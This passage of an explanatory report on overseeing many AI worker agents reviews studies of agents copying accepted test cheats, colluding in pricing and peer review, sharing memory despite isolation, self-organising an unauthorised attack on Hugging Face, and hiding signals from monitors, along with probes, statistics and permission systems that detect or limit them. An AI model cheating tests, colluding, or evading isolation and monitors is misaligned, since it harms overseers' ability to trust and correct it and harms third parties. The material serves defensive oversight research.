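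Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of that gap may have other causes, because more agents have a cheating neighbour in any network where cheating is common, whatever the reason. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule. In a different experiment, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

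One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites research in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to whether it will copy cheats.

About four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the total counts each agent once for every round it worked. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test that no honest agent could pass. This makes cheating unusually tempting, so cheating rates are probably lower in ordinary maintenance work. Even so, a company that tested its workers one at a time would have found the 7% cheating rate but not the 94% rate.

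### Learning to collude

Workers that interact repeatedly can also start coordinating to their mutual benefit without anyone suggesting it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents sold competing products and set new prices every round, each instructed to maximize its own profit. Two agents told to care about long-run profit ended up charging 22% more than the competitive price, while two focused only on immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price.

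Game theory explains why patience matters. Let $\pi_c$ be a seller's profit per round while both keep prices high, $\pi_d$ its profit in a round when it alone undercuts the other, and $\pi^*$ its profit at competitive prices. The discount factor $\delta$ is how much it values a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. If undercutting leads to competitive prices for ever after, keeping prices high pays when

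$$\frac{\pi_c}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_d + \frac{\delta\,\pi^*}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{\pi_d - \pi_c}{\pi_d - \pi^*}.$$

With profits of 10, 14 and 6, a seller keeps its price high if $\delta$ is at least 0.5.

The company could create a similar situation by accident. Suppose the planner asks two workers how many hours of computing a task needs, and gives it to the one with the lower estimate. If the same two workers bid every day and can see each other's past bids, they might learn to keep their estimates high. The pricing results suggest some precautions. When one seller had less access to the other's past prices, the increase fell from 22% to 7%. The increase was 3% with five sellers, although it was 36% with three. This is only an analogy, since a worker may not pursue tasks the way a seller pursues profit.

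Peer review is closer to the company's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, for ten rounds. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The log never fits into the short messages they can exchange, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Each agent then learns whether its partner's work was correct, and earns 10 points if its verdict matched. The agents got about 87% of their tasks right, so following the rule earned about 1.3 points per round on average, while breaking it by accepting the work earned about 8.7.

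Agents followed the rule at first, then wrote notes to themselves that loosened it and began accepting unread work. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted unread work in 65% of episodes. Luo and colleagues report that the game's designers had seen this at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

More capable workers make the problem worse, because a reviewer that insists on evidence is then "wrong" more often. Suppose a developer scores right and wrong verdicts as $+1$ and $-1$, and subtracts a further $\lambda$ for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that rejecting unread work pays better only if

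$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when the workers are right 87% of the time, and 36 when they are right 95% of the time.

Waiving a rule that nobody can satisfy is a mild and arguably sensible form of collusion, but it is harder to excuse when agents continue after the reason for it is gone. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents from three models at the point where they had started to collude, then resumed each history with one thing changed. In 9 pairs the agents had openly agreed to accept each other's work, and in the rest they had relaxed the rule separately. When told that the rewards had stopped, the pairs still accepted each other's work without reading it in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Pairs that had never received rewards never did this.

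### Workers that organized themselves

Far more elaborate cooperation arose in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

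One agent became a coordinator, though nobody had put any of them in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the agents' message board while it was active, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. METR sampled 30 runs and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming work and for telling others to stop. Some recruited agents near the end of their budgets, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. Agents recognized that the attack had nothing to do with their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

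The estimate of the coordinator's reach is rough. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and the agents made mistakes.

These parallel test runs show that workers can form their own hierarchy. In the company, the planner might keep assigning maintenance tasks while some of its workers took other assignments from another worker. The runs had no trusted orchestrator, so they can't show that one would have failed.

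### Keeping workers apart

Isolation prevents workers from influencing or coordinating with one another if they are actually isolated. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of two agents half of an arithmetic problem, so that neither could solve it alone. Each agent also had a place to store notes. The instructions presented it as the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but the two agents shared it with each other and with two more working on unrelated problems. The researchers built two separate versions of the experiment. Both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, because each stored its half and then came across the other's. When the researchers made the storage private and changed nothing else, the pairs never succeeded.

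These agents did nothing wrong, and they may not have realized that other agents were there. But the result shows how little it takes to connect workers. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs when an ordinary instruction told them to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one run without it. The July incident likewise began in separate environments that all had access to the same service.

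The company's workers share code, so it can't isolate them completely, but it could give each one a private copy and merge a change only after the planner approves it. Workers would then see only each other's approved changes, which is closer to the separate questioning that multi-prover proofs require. This would slow down jobs in which two programs have to change together, and a worker could still hide a message in an approved change.

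### Mixing models

Isolating workers can't change the habits that copies of a model share. The natural remedy is to use different models, but this helps only partly. Ballestero and colleagues found that, without any reward for matching, agreement averaged 36% across all pairs of models, compared with 58% for copies and 14% for people. Different models can also share a rule of thumb. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same decision on 91% to 95% of identification numbers, compared with 53% expected by chance.

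A difference in model size seems to matter even less. In the pricing experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model still raised prices by 21%, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Pairing a language model with a simple trial-and-error learning program limited the increase to between 2% and 8%. How an agent makes decisions may therefore matter more than how capable it is.

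Introducing a new model does not necessarily break up existing collusion. Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a new agent running a different model and kept the rewards in place. Within five episodes the pair was colluding again in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. The new agent always began by rejecting, then learned from the same rewards as its predecessor. In the July incident, about 5% of the agents were instances of a second OpenAI model, and they also took part.

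Different models are probably most useful in different roles. Based on its record in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 would be a good candidate for reviewing the work of models that copy cheats. The company should choose its reviewer by testing candidates on records that show accepted violations, since a test without them wouldn't reveal whether a candidate is influenced by them.

### Removing violations and warning workers

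Workers copy even rejected cheats, so the planner should probably also delete them from the record. Vaid leaves this question to future research, so the support for it is indirect. When a fresh agent took over a job with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on the next problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, a small difference. Once the rewards had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in all of Cahyono's pairs. Deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually didn't end it. A thorough reset also erases anything useful the workers had learned.

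The evidence for honest warnings is stronger. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two messages, 2 did. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

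When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The planner should therefore approve a change only after it passes tests that the workers can't see. A warning also has to reach the workers as a message, because a note placed in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

Warnings require someone to notice the problem and speak up. Vaid had planted 64 honest agents in the networks to do this. The company can't count on any of 100 copies of an untrusted model being honest, so the planner might have to send the warnings itself, and it may not understand the work well enough to know when to send them.

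### Tasks that workers can't do honestly

Many agents in Vaid's experiments, the review game and the July incident faced a task they couldn't complete within the rules. Vaid's problems had a broken test, the reviewers could never receive the logs they needed, and METR found that the first agents to look for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. This is a reason not to expect such high rates of misconduct in ordinary work.

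Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that complete logs could get through. Agents that had been colluding immediately began reading the logs. Out of 45 pieces of deliberately faulty work per model, two models accepted none and the third accepted two. Penalties had been much less effective. Even with a message that named the violation, two of the three models kept colluding in more than 80% of episodes.

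The company will still set some impossible tasks without knowing it. Giving workers permission to stop and report the problem isn't enough. Vaid's agents had that permission, but the record marked only code that passed the visible tests as accepted, so an honest report never counted as a success. The planner could instead accept a well-supported report of a broken test as finished work.

Training can also reduce collusion. Luo and colleagues made agents' rewards depend on whether they had the evidence for a verdict. With the complete log, a right verdict earned $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned $-1$, whether or not the work was correct. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable loss in the agents' own work, and a trained agent kept refusing to collude even when its partner was untrained. The evidence comes from a single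 game, but the company could train its planner the same way and have ordinary software confirm that the full log has arrived before the planner can approve anything.

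## Can drift be detected when it shows only in the whole?

Adding up what all the workers do can reveal drift that no single worker shows. Suppose each of the company's 100 workers starts using slightly more computing time than its tasks need. A planner that judged the workers one at a time would notice nothing unusual, while the company's bill rose by a tenth. But the total also changes for harmless reasons, and those changes can hide drift or be mistaken for it.

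### What the planner can measure

Every request and report passes through the planner, so it can count a good deal without understanding the work:

| Measurement | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Computing time requested and used | Planner |
| Credentials requested, and credentials still active after a task ends | Planner |
| New workers requested | Planner |
| Money spent | Planner |
| Messages and shared files: who wrote them and who could read them | Planner |
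| Internal activations | Only whoever runs the worker models |

Counting is useful because an orchestrator can't read everything. *Transect* (2026) describes a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent carried out AI research with the help of other agents, making 554 tool calls and starting helpers 79 times. The run produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work, so an orchestrator would have had to read more than 11 million tokens to see everything its helpers wrote.

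Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. The company can record them if it runs the workers on its own machines. If it rents closed models over the internet, it receives only their output, so the models' developer would have to monitor the activations.

### One extra unit each

Suppose each worker uses an average of 10 units of computing time a week, with a standard deviation of 3, and then every worker's use rises by 1 unit. Each worker is now $1/3 \approx 0.33$ standard deviations above normal, which is far too little to notice.

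The total has risen from 1,000 units to 1,100. If the workers' usage varies independently, many of the ups and downs cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is $3\sqrt{100} = 30$. The total is $100/30 \approx 3.3$ standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a weekly total this high about once in 44 years.

The cancelling depends on independence. If the usage of any two workers has correlation $\rho$, a rise of $\delta$ in each of $n$ workers puts the total

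$$z = \frac{n\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}}$$

standard deviations above normal, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one worker. With $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the total grows from 30 to 99, and $z$ falls from 3.3 to 1.0. Chance would produce a week like that every month or two. Hiring more workers wouldn't help, since even 1,000 of them would only raise $z$ to 1.05. A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, but whatever causes it pushes all the workers in the same direction, so its effect never cancels.

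The assumed spread is realistic, at least for repeats of the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 programming tasks four times. The highest token count for a task was typically about twice the lowest, which is roughly what a standard deviation of 3 on an average of 10 would produce. In extreme cases the ratio was 30. The company's workers also do different tasks, so their usage would vary more.

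Shared causes are easy to find. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarizes research showing that token use depends on the model, the software around it and the programming language, and only weakly on how difficult experts think the task is. A new version of the worker model could therefore change token use for all 100 workers at once. The planner could do the same. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), shortening a full task specification to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task. If the planner began writing shorter instructions, each worker might go from 10 units to almost 13, three times the drift in the example.

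The planner could try to correct for this by estimating what each task should need. The workers' own forecasts are a poor guide. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.39 between a model's forecast and its actual use, and every model they tested underestimated its use. A cheap trial run works better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that one eleven-cent run reduced the typical error in predicting spending on a new task, under different instructions and settings, from 161% to 36%. But the trial run uses the same worker model, so any drift in the model also affects the estimate.

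Drift may be easier to detect in a quantity that innocent causes hardly affect. Workers may need more computing time during a difficult week or after a change of model, but neither is a reason to keep a password after the task is over. The normal number of leftover credentials is zero whatever the workers are doing, so the planner can investigate each one without any statistics.

### A baseline that drifts

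Computing time has no natural zero, so the planner has to estimate what is normal from past weeks. Suppose it compares each week's total with the average of the previous four, and each worker's use rises by 0.1 units a week. The total then rises by 10 units a week and is always 25 units above the recent average. That is less than one standard deviation, so the planner never raises an alarm, even though the workers are using 52% more computing time after a year.

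With a fixed baseline from the first few weeks, the rise would reach three standard deviations after nine weeks. But a fixed baseline goes out of date whenever the company changes its worker model or the kind of work it assigns. Somebody then has to decide whether the new level is acceptable, and a planner that resets the baseline after every change could end up approving the drift.

Simulations show that this could get worse if drift speeds up or alarm thresholds are set too high. In *Agent Drift* (2026), the stability score of simulated teams fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions early on and by 0.19 later. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a poor method of estimating normal variation set the alarm threshold for one drifting agent at 0.126, while a better method gave about 0.052. With the higher threshold, the agent received only a mild warning. The speed of drift in such simulations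 depends on their designers' assumptions, so neither is evidence of how fast real workers drift.

Comparing workers with one another fails if they copy one another. There is a well-documented case from May and June 2026, when thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit some small public wikis and began leaving answers there for later agents. (Agents from the same testing system carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.) Most were active for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied how they chose between competing ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If a share $f$ of the uses already on a page had form A, the next agent wrote A with probability

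$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,f.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A on a page that contains only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance of writing B on a page that contains only A. For terms coined on the wikis, the two add up to about 0.09, so the agents mostly copy what is already on the page. Agents like these look normal beside their neighbours even while the whole population moves to a new convention. The same would be true of workers that copied a habit of keeping credentials.

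The planner could get around this by giving a fresh worker the same task twice, once with the shared record and once without it. A large difference between the two results would show that the record was changing the workers' behaviour, as it did in Vaid's experiments on cheating.

Agents don't always drift together. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) followed what agents wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that each one drifted modestly in its own direction. Changes in different directions partly cancel when added up, so a total would mostly miss this drift, but the combined effect is also smaller.

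### Searching for an unknown group

If only a few workers collude, the other workers' usage can mask theirs in the total. The planner can't identify the colluders in advance, and 100 workers can form about $10^{30}$ different groups of two or more.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treat the search as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that no group colludes, and the alternative is that some unknown group $G$ does. If the planner knew which group to suspect and how the scores of colluding and honest workers were distributed, the best test would be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed scores $x$ are if $G$ colludes than if nobody does. Since it doesn't know $G$, it can take the largest ratio over all possible groups,

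$$\Lambda(x) = \max_G \frac{p_G(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

or average the ratios. Neither choice is always best, because the best test depends on how many workers collude and how strongly it shows in each one. Two simple tests make the problem clear. The planner could look at the highest score among the 100 workers or at their total. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they detect the following:

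| What has changed | Highest score detects it | Total detects it |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, by 5 standard deviations | 90% | 3% |
| Ten workers, by 2 standard deviations each | 36% | 37% |
| All 100 workers, by 0.33 standard deviations each | 4% | 84% |

A test built for groups of any size is a natural choice for the middle case. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapt a method that epidemiologists and others use to find unusual clusters. For each possible group $C$ among $n$ workers, it compares the group's average score with everyone else's:

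$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|} + \frac{1}{n-|C|}}}.$$

For any size, the most suspicious group consists of the workers with the highest scores, so a program only has to sort the 100 workers by score and check 99 groups. But the method compares workers with one another, so it can't detect a change that all of them share. The planner would still need the total for that.

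Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they think there probably isn't one. In their experiments, the most successful method varied with the model and the task.

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A planner that ran 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would have a 63% chance of at least one. Rose and colleagues describe a solution based on betting. The planner starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on collusion every week, at odds that give it no expected profit if nobody is colluding. In that case, the chance that its money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however long it bets. The planner can therefore let weak evidence accumulate and raise the alarm if its money reaches $100. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests of the idea to later work. The method also depends on knowing how honest workers behave, which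 is uncertain when the baseline drifts.

### Reading activations

Usage figures are an indirect sign of collusion. Rose and colleagues looked for a more direct one in the models' activations. They set up committees of four AI agents that chose between two options, and in half of the runs they told two members to secretly steer the vote. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish the colluders from the honest members, and combined the four members' scores into one score for each run.

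They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Without training the probe further, the researchers applied it to a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and hid the count in ordinary table talk so that a partner could adjust its bets. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts after seeing some examples from the committees, and caught 11 of 20 collusive runs. The best way of combining the probe's scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four openly available models.

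The probe did worse on tasks more like the company's, such as sabotaged code reviews. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs.

Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude, in a review game much like the one Luo and colleagues used. Agents accepted work they couldn't properly check in 229 of 480 rounds, and their explanations mentioned coordination in only 2 of those. A planner that read the explanations would have missed nearly all of these cases. The probe also missed many of them. Its best AUROC was 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues aren't sure that the agents colluded deliberately, since some may have judged badly.

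The text may contain more evidence than those explanations suggest. Mohsin and Rahman found that, on published episodes of the same game, a simple program that looked only at which words the agents used reached an AUROC of 0.89, while their own probe scored 0.50. They attribute the difference to agents colluding openly in their messages to each other. The two studies examined different episodes and different parts of the text, but the planner clearly should read workers' messages to each other as well as the reasons they give for their decisions.

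### An instruction or a decision?

Every colluder in Rose and colleagues' training data had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained the same way as the published one couldn't distinguish these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46).

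They then trained a better probe by including the refusers among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The drop was smaller with two other models and on a code-review task, where the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing text gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could explain part of the fall, but most of the signal seems to have come from the instruction.

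Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reveal an agent's decision to join the plot by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of attempts. More examples of agents that joined didn't improve the probe, and most of its false alarms were about agents coordinating honestly in private.

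Another of their experiments is closer to the company's situation, because the company worries that its workers may have picked up bad goals in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to push through the option that the evidence didn't support, so the goal didn't have to appear in their instructions. The probe that had relied on the instruction separated these agents from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set earlier, it also raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of runs without the implanted goal. The probe for decisions raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the runs with the goal. Activations therefore contain useful evidence about such agents, but the company would need to find the right threshold to use it. The agents had learned the goal from examples of instructed colluders, so a goal that arose by itself might look different.

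A newer method, from Molinari and Bettineschi's *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), compares the internal states of pairs of agents and needs no labelled examples of collusion. On the committee task, it kept 85% of the labelled probes' advantage over guessing. In 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, it also split the agents correctly into colluders and others, but it couldn't identify which group was colluding. Molinari and Bettineschi tested it on the same instructed collusion as Rose and colleagues, so it too may be detecting the instruction.

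### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the workers' joint tasks involves collusion, and the company uses the probe for decisions. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 are collusive and the probe catches 45 of them. It also raises false alarms in 1% of the 99,900 honest tasks, which makes 999. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{45}{45 + 999} \approx 4\%.$$

If the workers complete 1,000 joint tasks a day, the company gets about ten false alarms a day and catches a real case roughly every two days. Catching more of the collusion would help little, because even if the probe caught every case at the same false-alarm rate, 91% of its alarms would still be false.

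A stricter threshold helps more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 19% of the alarms would be true, but Mohsin and Rahman's probe caught only 24% of attempts at collusion. A rate that low is also hard to verify. They measured it on 3,894 honest episodes, which allowed only about four false alarms. The company would need thousands of tasks it knew to be honest, and new ones when the work changed. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their instruction-reading probe between committee votes and code reviews, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%.

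The planner could also run a second check on each flagged task. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about two-thirds of the tasks that failed both would be truly collusive. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it would be better to pair a probe with a very different check, such as a count of leftover credentials.

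These figures also depend on the assumed rate of collusion, and nobody knows the rate among real workers. If 1 task in 20 were collusive, about 70% of the original probe's alarms would be true. Two companies with different collusion rates could therefore be justified in responding very differently to the same alarm.

### Measuring coordination itself

Some coordination can't be detected by checking each worker separately or by looking at a simple total. Suppose two workers each set a switch by tossing a coin, and a file becomes public if exactly one switch is on. An observer has to know both switches to tell whether the file is public, because either one alone gives no information about it. Information theorists use the term synergy for information that the parts carry together but none carries alone.

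Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed ways to measure it. Let $X_{k,t}$ be what agent $k$ does at time $t$, and let $V_t$ describe the group as a whole. The mutual information $I$ between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One of the measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

If $S$ is positive, the group's present state predicts its future better than the separate contributions of its members can explain.

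Riedl tested this with groups of ten agents that each named a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum keeps swinging past the target, so they have to take on different roles without talking. Riedl compared the results with scrambled data. One method shifted each agent's record in time, which preserves its own habits but breaks any alignment with the others. The groups showed synergy, and telling agents to think about what the others might do made their behaviour more aligned.

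This approach has two drawbacks for the planner. Only about 3.5% of the 600 main groups were significant at the usual 5% level on their own, no more than chance would produce, and the clear result came from pooling them. The company has one group of workers, so it would need many comparable weeks of data. The measure also subtracts what the agents have in common. If ten identical workers each carried half a bit of information about next week's total, and so did this week's total, $S$ would be $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$. $S$ would be lowest when the workers moved in step, which is the kind of drift that is easy to see in the company's total.

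A high score isn't necessarily bad, either. In Riedl's experiments, groups did better when they combined synergy with alignment on the shared goal, so a planner that flagged all coordination as suspicious would flag some of its best teams. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests for checking whether a team is more than the sum of its parts, not whether it is misbehaving. Riedl used a single game, and several of the measures cover only pairs of agents, so they can miss coordination that requires three. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which looks for groups in models' internal representations, has the same limitation and recommends its method only for choosing what to inspect more closely.

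### Naming the culprit without finding the fault

A team may know which member to blame without understanding what has gone wrong. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied this in 720 episodes of a cooking game. Four AI agents had three minutes to make as many soups as they could, chatting as they worked. In most episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

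Misplacing ingredients resembles drift. Each misplaced tomato costs a few steps, and the damage appears only later, when the cook has nothing to put in the pot. Teams took about 30 actions longer to notice this than the other kinds of misbehaviour, and it cost them the most soups. With their normal instructions, they did as follows:

| Misbehaviour | Teammates named the culprit | One message named the culprit and described the problem |
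|---|---|---|
| Breaking promises | 90% | 61% |
| Taking over others' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Misplacing ingredients | 97% | 31% |

Performance clearly recovered after detection only when the culprit had been breaking promises. Teammates could see that a promise had been broken, and often did the job themselves. When ingredients went missing, they mostly kept asking the culprit to bring more. The 97% also overstates how much they understood, because such a request counted as naming the culprit even if nobody suspected anything.

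Heo and colleagues then told the agents to watch for and confront whoever was causing trouble. Teams with misplaced ingredients improved from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But teams with no misbehaving member fell 37.5%, from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault and kept interrupting each other. The company would lose output in a similar way if its planner questioned workers about every small rise in usage.

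The game was short and fast, and its teams had no supervisor with an overall view, so a planner might do better. Heo and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the stock of ingredients and the rate of finished soups, and stepping in only when those figures justify it.

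## Can the orchestrator stop what it detects, and at what cost?

An orchestrator has several ways to stop a worker, but some only prevent further harm. Suppose the company's planner finds that a worker still has a password to the customer database a week after finishing its task. The planner can revoke the password at once, but that doesn't recover any records the worker has copied or close any accounts it has opened.

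| Action | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The access, computing time or helpers the worker asked for | Everything the worker already has, and its ability to ask again or through another worker |
| Withhold the next subtask | The worker's part in later stages | Its access from earlier stages and any programs it left running |
| Cap a budget | Spending above the cap | Harm that costs little, such as reading a password |
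| Withdraw a credential | Further use of that credential | Copied data and any other access the worker gained with it |
| End a worker | Whatever that instance would have done next | Its code, its notes and the other 99 copies of the same model |

Because most alarms about collusion may be false, the planner should start with actions it can undo. Holding back a subtask for another check only delays that subtask and every worker waiting for its result. Ending a worker is more disruptive because that can erase a day's worth of context about the code. The replacement is also a copy of the same model and will read the same shared record, through which even rejected cheats can spread.

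Budget caps take effect before any overuse occurs, but they also stop honest work. In the earlier example, the workers normally use 1,000 units of computing time a week. If the company caps the total at 1,050 and the workers' usage varies independently, honest work will reach the cap in about 5% of weeks. With a correlation of 0.1 between workers, that rises to about 31%. When honest work reaches the cap, the planner has to leave some of it unfinished or ask for a higher cap.

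### Judgement and ordinary code

The planner can enforce a limit by reading a worker's request and judging whether to grant it. Ordinary code can also enforce a limit by checking each action before it reaches the company's systems and blocking forbidden ones, regardless of what any model has written.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that narrows permissions each time one agent delegates to another. Each agent's permissions list the resources $R$ it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions $X$ it may not perform. When the planner delegates to a worker, the system calculates

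$$R_{\text{worker}} = R_{\text{planner}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{worker}} = X_{\text{planner}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

The worker may use only the resources, action types and data classes that are open to both the planner and its own role, and it must obey the prohibitions on both. Budgets can only shrink. A worker therefore can't give a helper access that it lacks, and even if it persuaded the planner to grant everything, it would get no more than the company had given the planner.

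The list $X$ covers actions that are harmless separately but can be harmful together. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential records or to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga tested the limits by inserting harmful actions directly into the agents' work, so that the test did not rely on a model's good behaviour. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the limits, depending on the kind of work, and in none with them. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The limits also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve the actions that the system held back.

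The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. In another test, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. The record of past actions also resets each session, so it wouldn't catch access built up slowly over a year. The company could run everything as one long session, but then one worker reading customer records for a good reason would prevent the other 99 from sending anything outside.

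### Permissions that end with the task

Least privilege, or granting only what the current task needs, limits the damage from both malicious and mistaken workers, even if nobody raises an alarm. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a programming language. Agents act by writing code, and a compiler checks each piece before any of it runs. To open a file or use a network, the code must hold a value that represents permission to do so. The compiler rejects code that uses a permission it doesn't have or keeps one beyond the part of the program that granted it.

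In one example, the model can read a file while it has permission, but the compiler rejects the code if the model tries to return a function that could read files later. Under such a system, the company's workers couldn't keep database access after a task ends in case they need it later. This works only for access that goes through the language, so developers must also prevent the code from launching outside programs.

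Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions, known as prompt injections. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. On 392 customer-service tasks from another test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% through LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a gap of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". At least some of the gap probably reflects the difficulty of writing code that compiles, since the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code for retail tasks.

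The compiler enforces whatever permissions a developer grants, but it can't determine which ones a task needs. Fixing permissions by role avoids having to decide this for each task. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a drug-discovery system where a supervisor directs specialized workers. Program code removes tools from each worker's list according to its role, so a worker that searches the literature can't start a compute-heavy simulation of how molecules bind to a protein. With the same underlying model, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right, and Biomni, an existing biomedical agent, got 20. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks Mozi failed because of the tool filter.

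Roles would help the company less, because most of its workers are programmers who do similar work. If one programmer in a hundred needs the customer database, the company must either give all of them access or have someone judge whether to make an exception.

### A planner that never reads the replies

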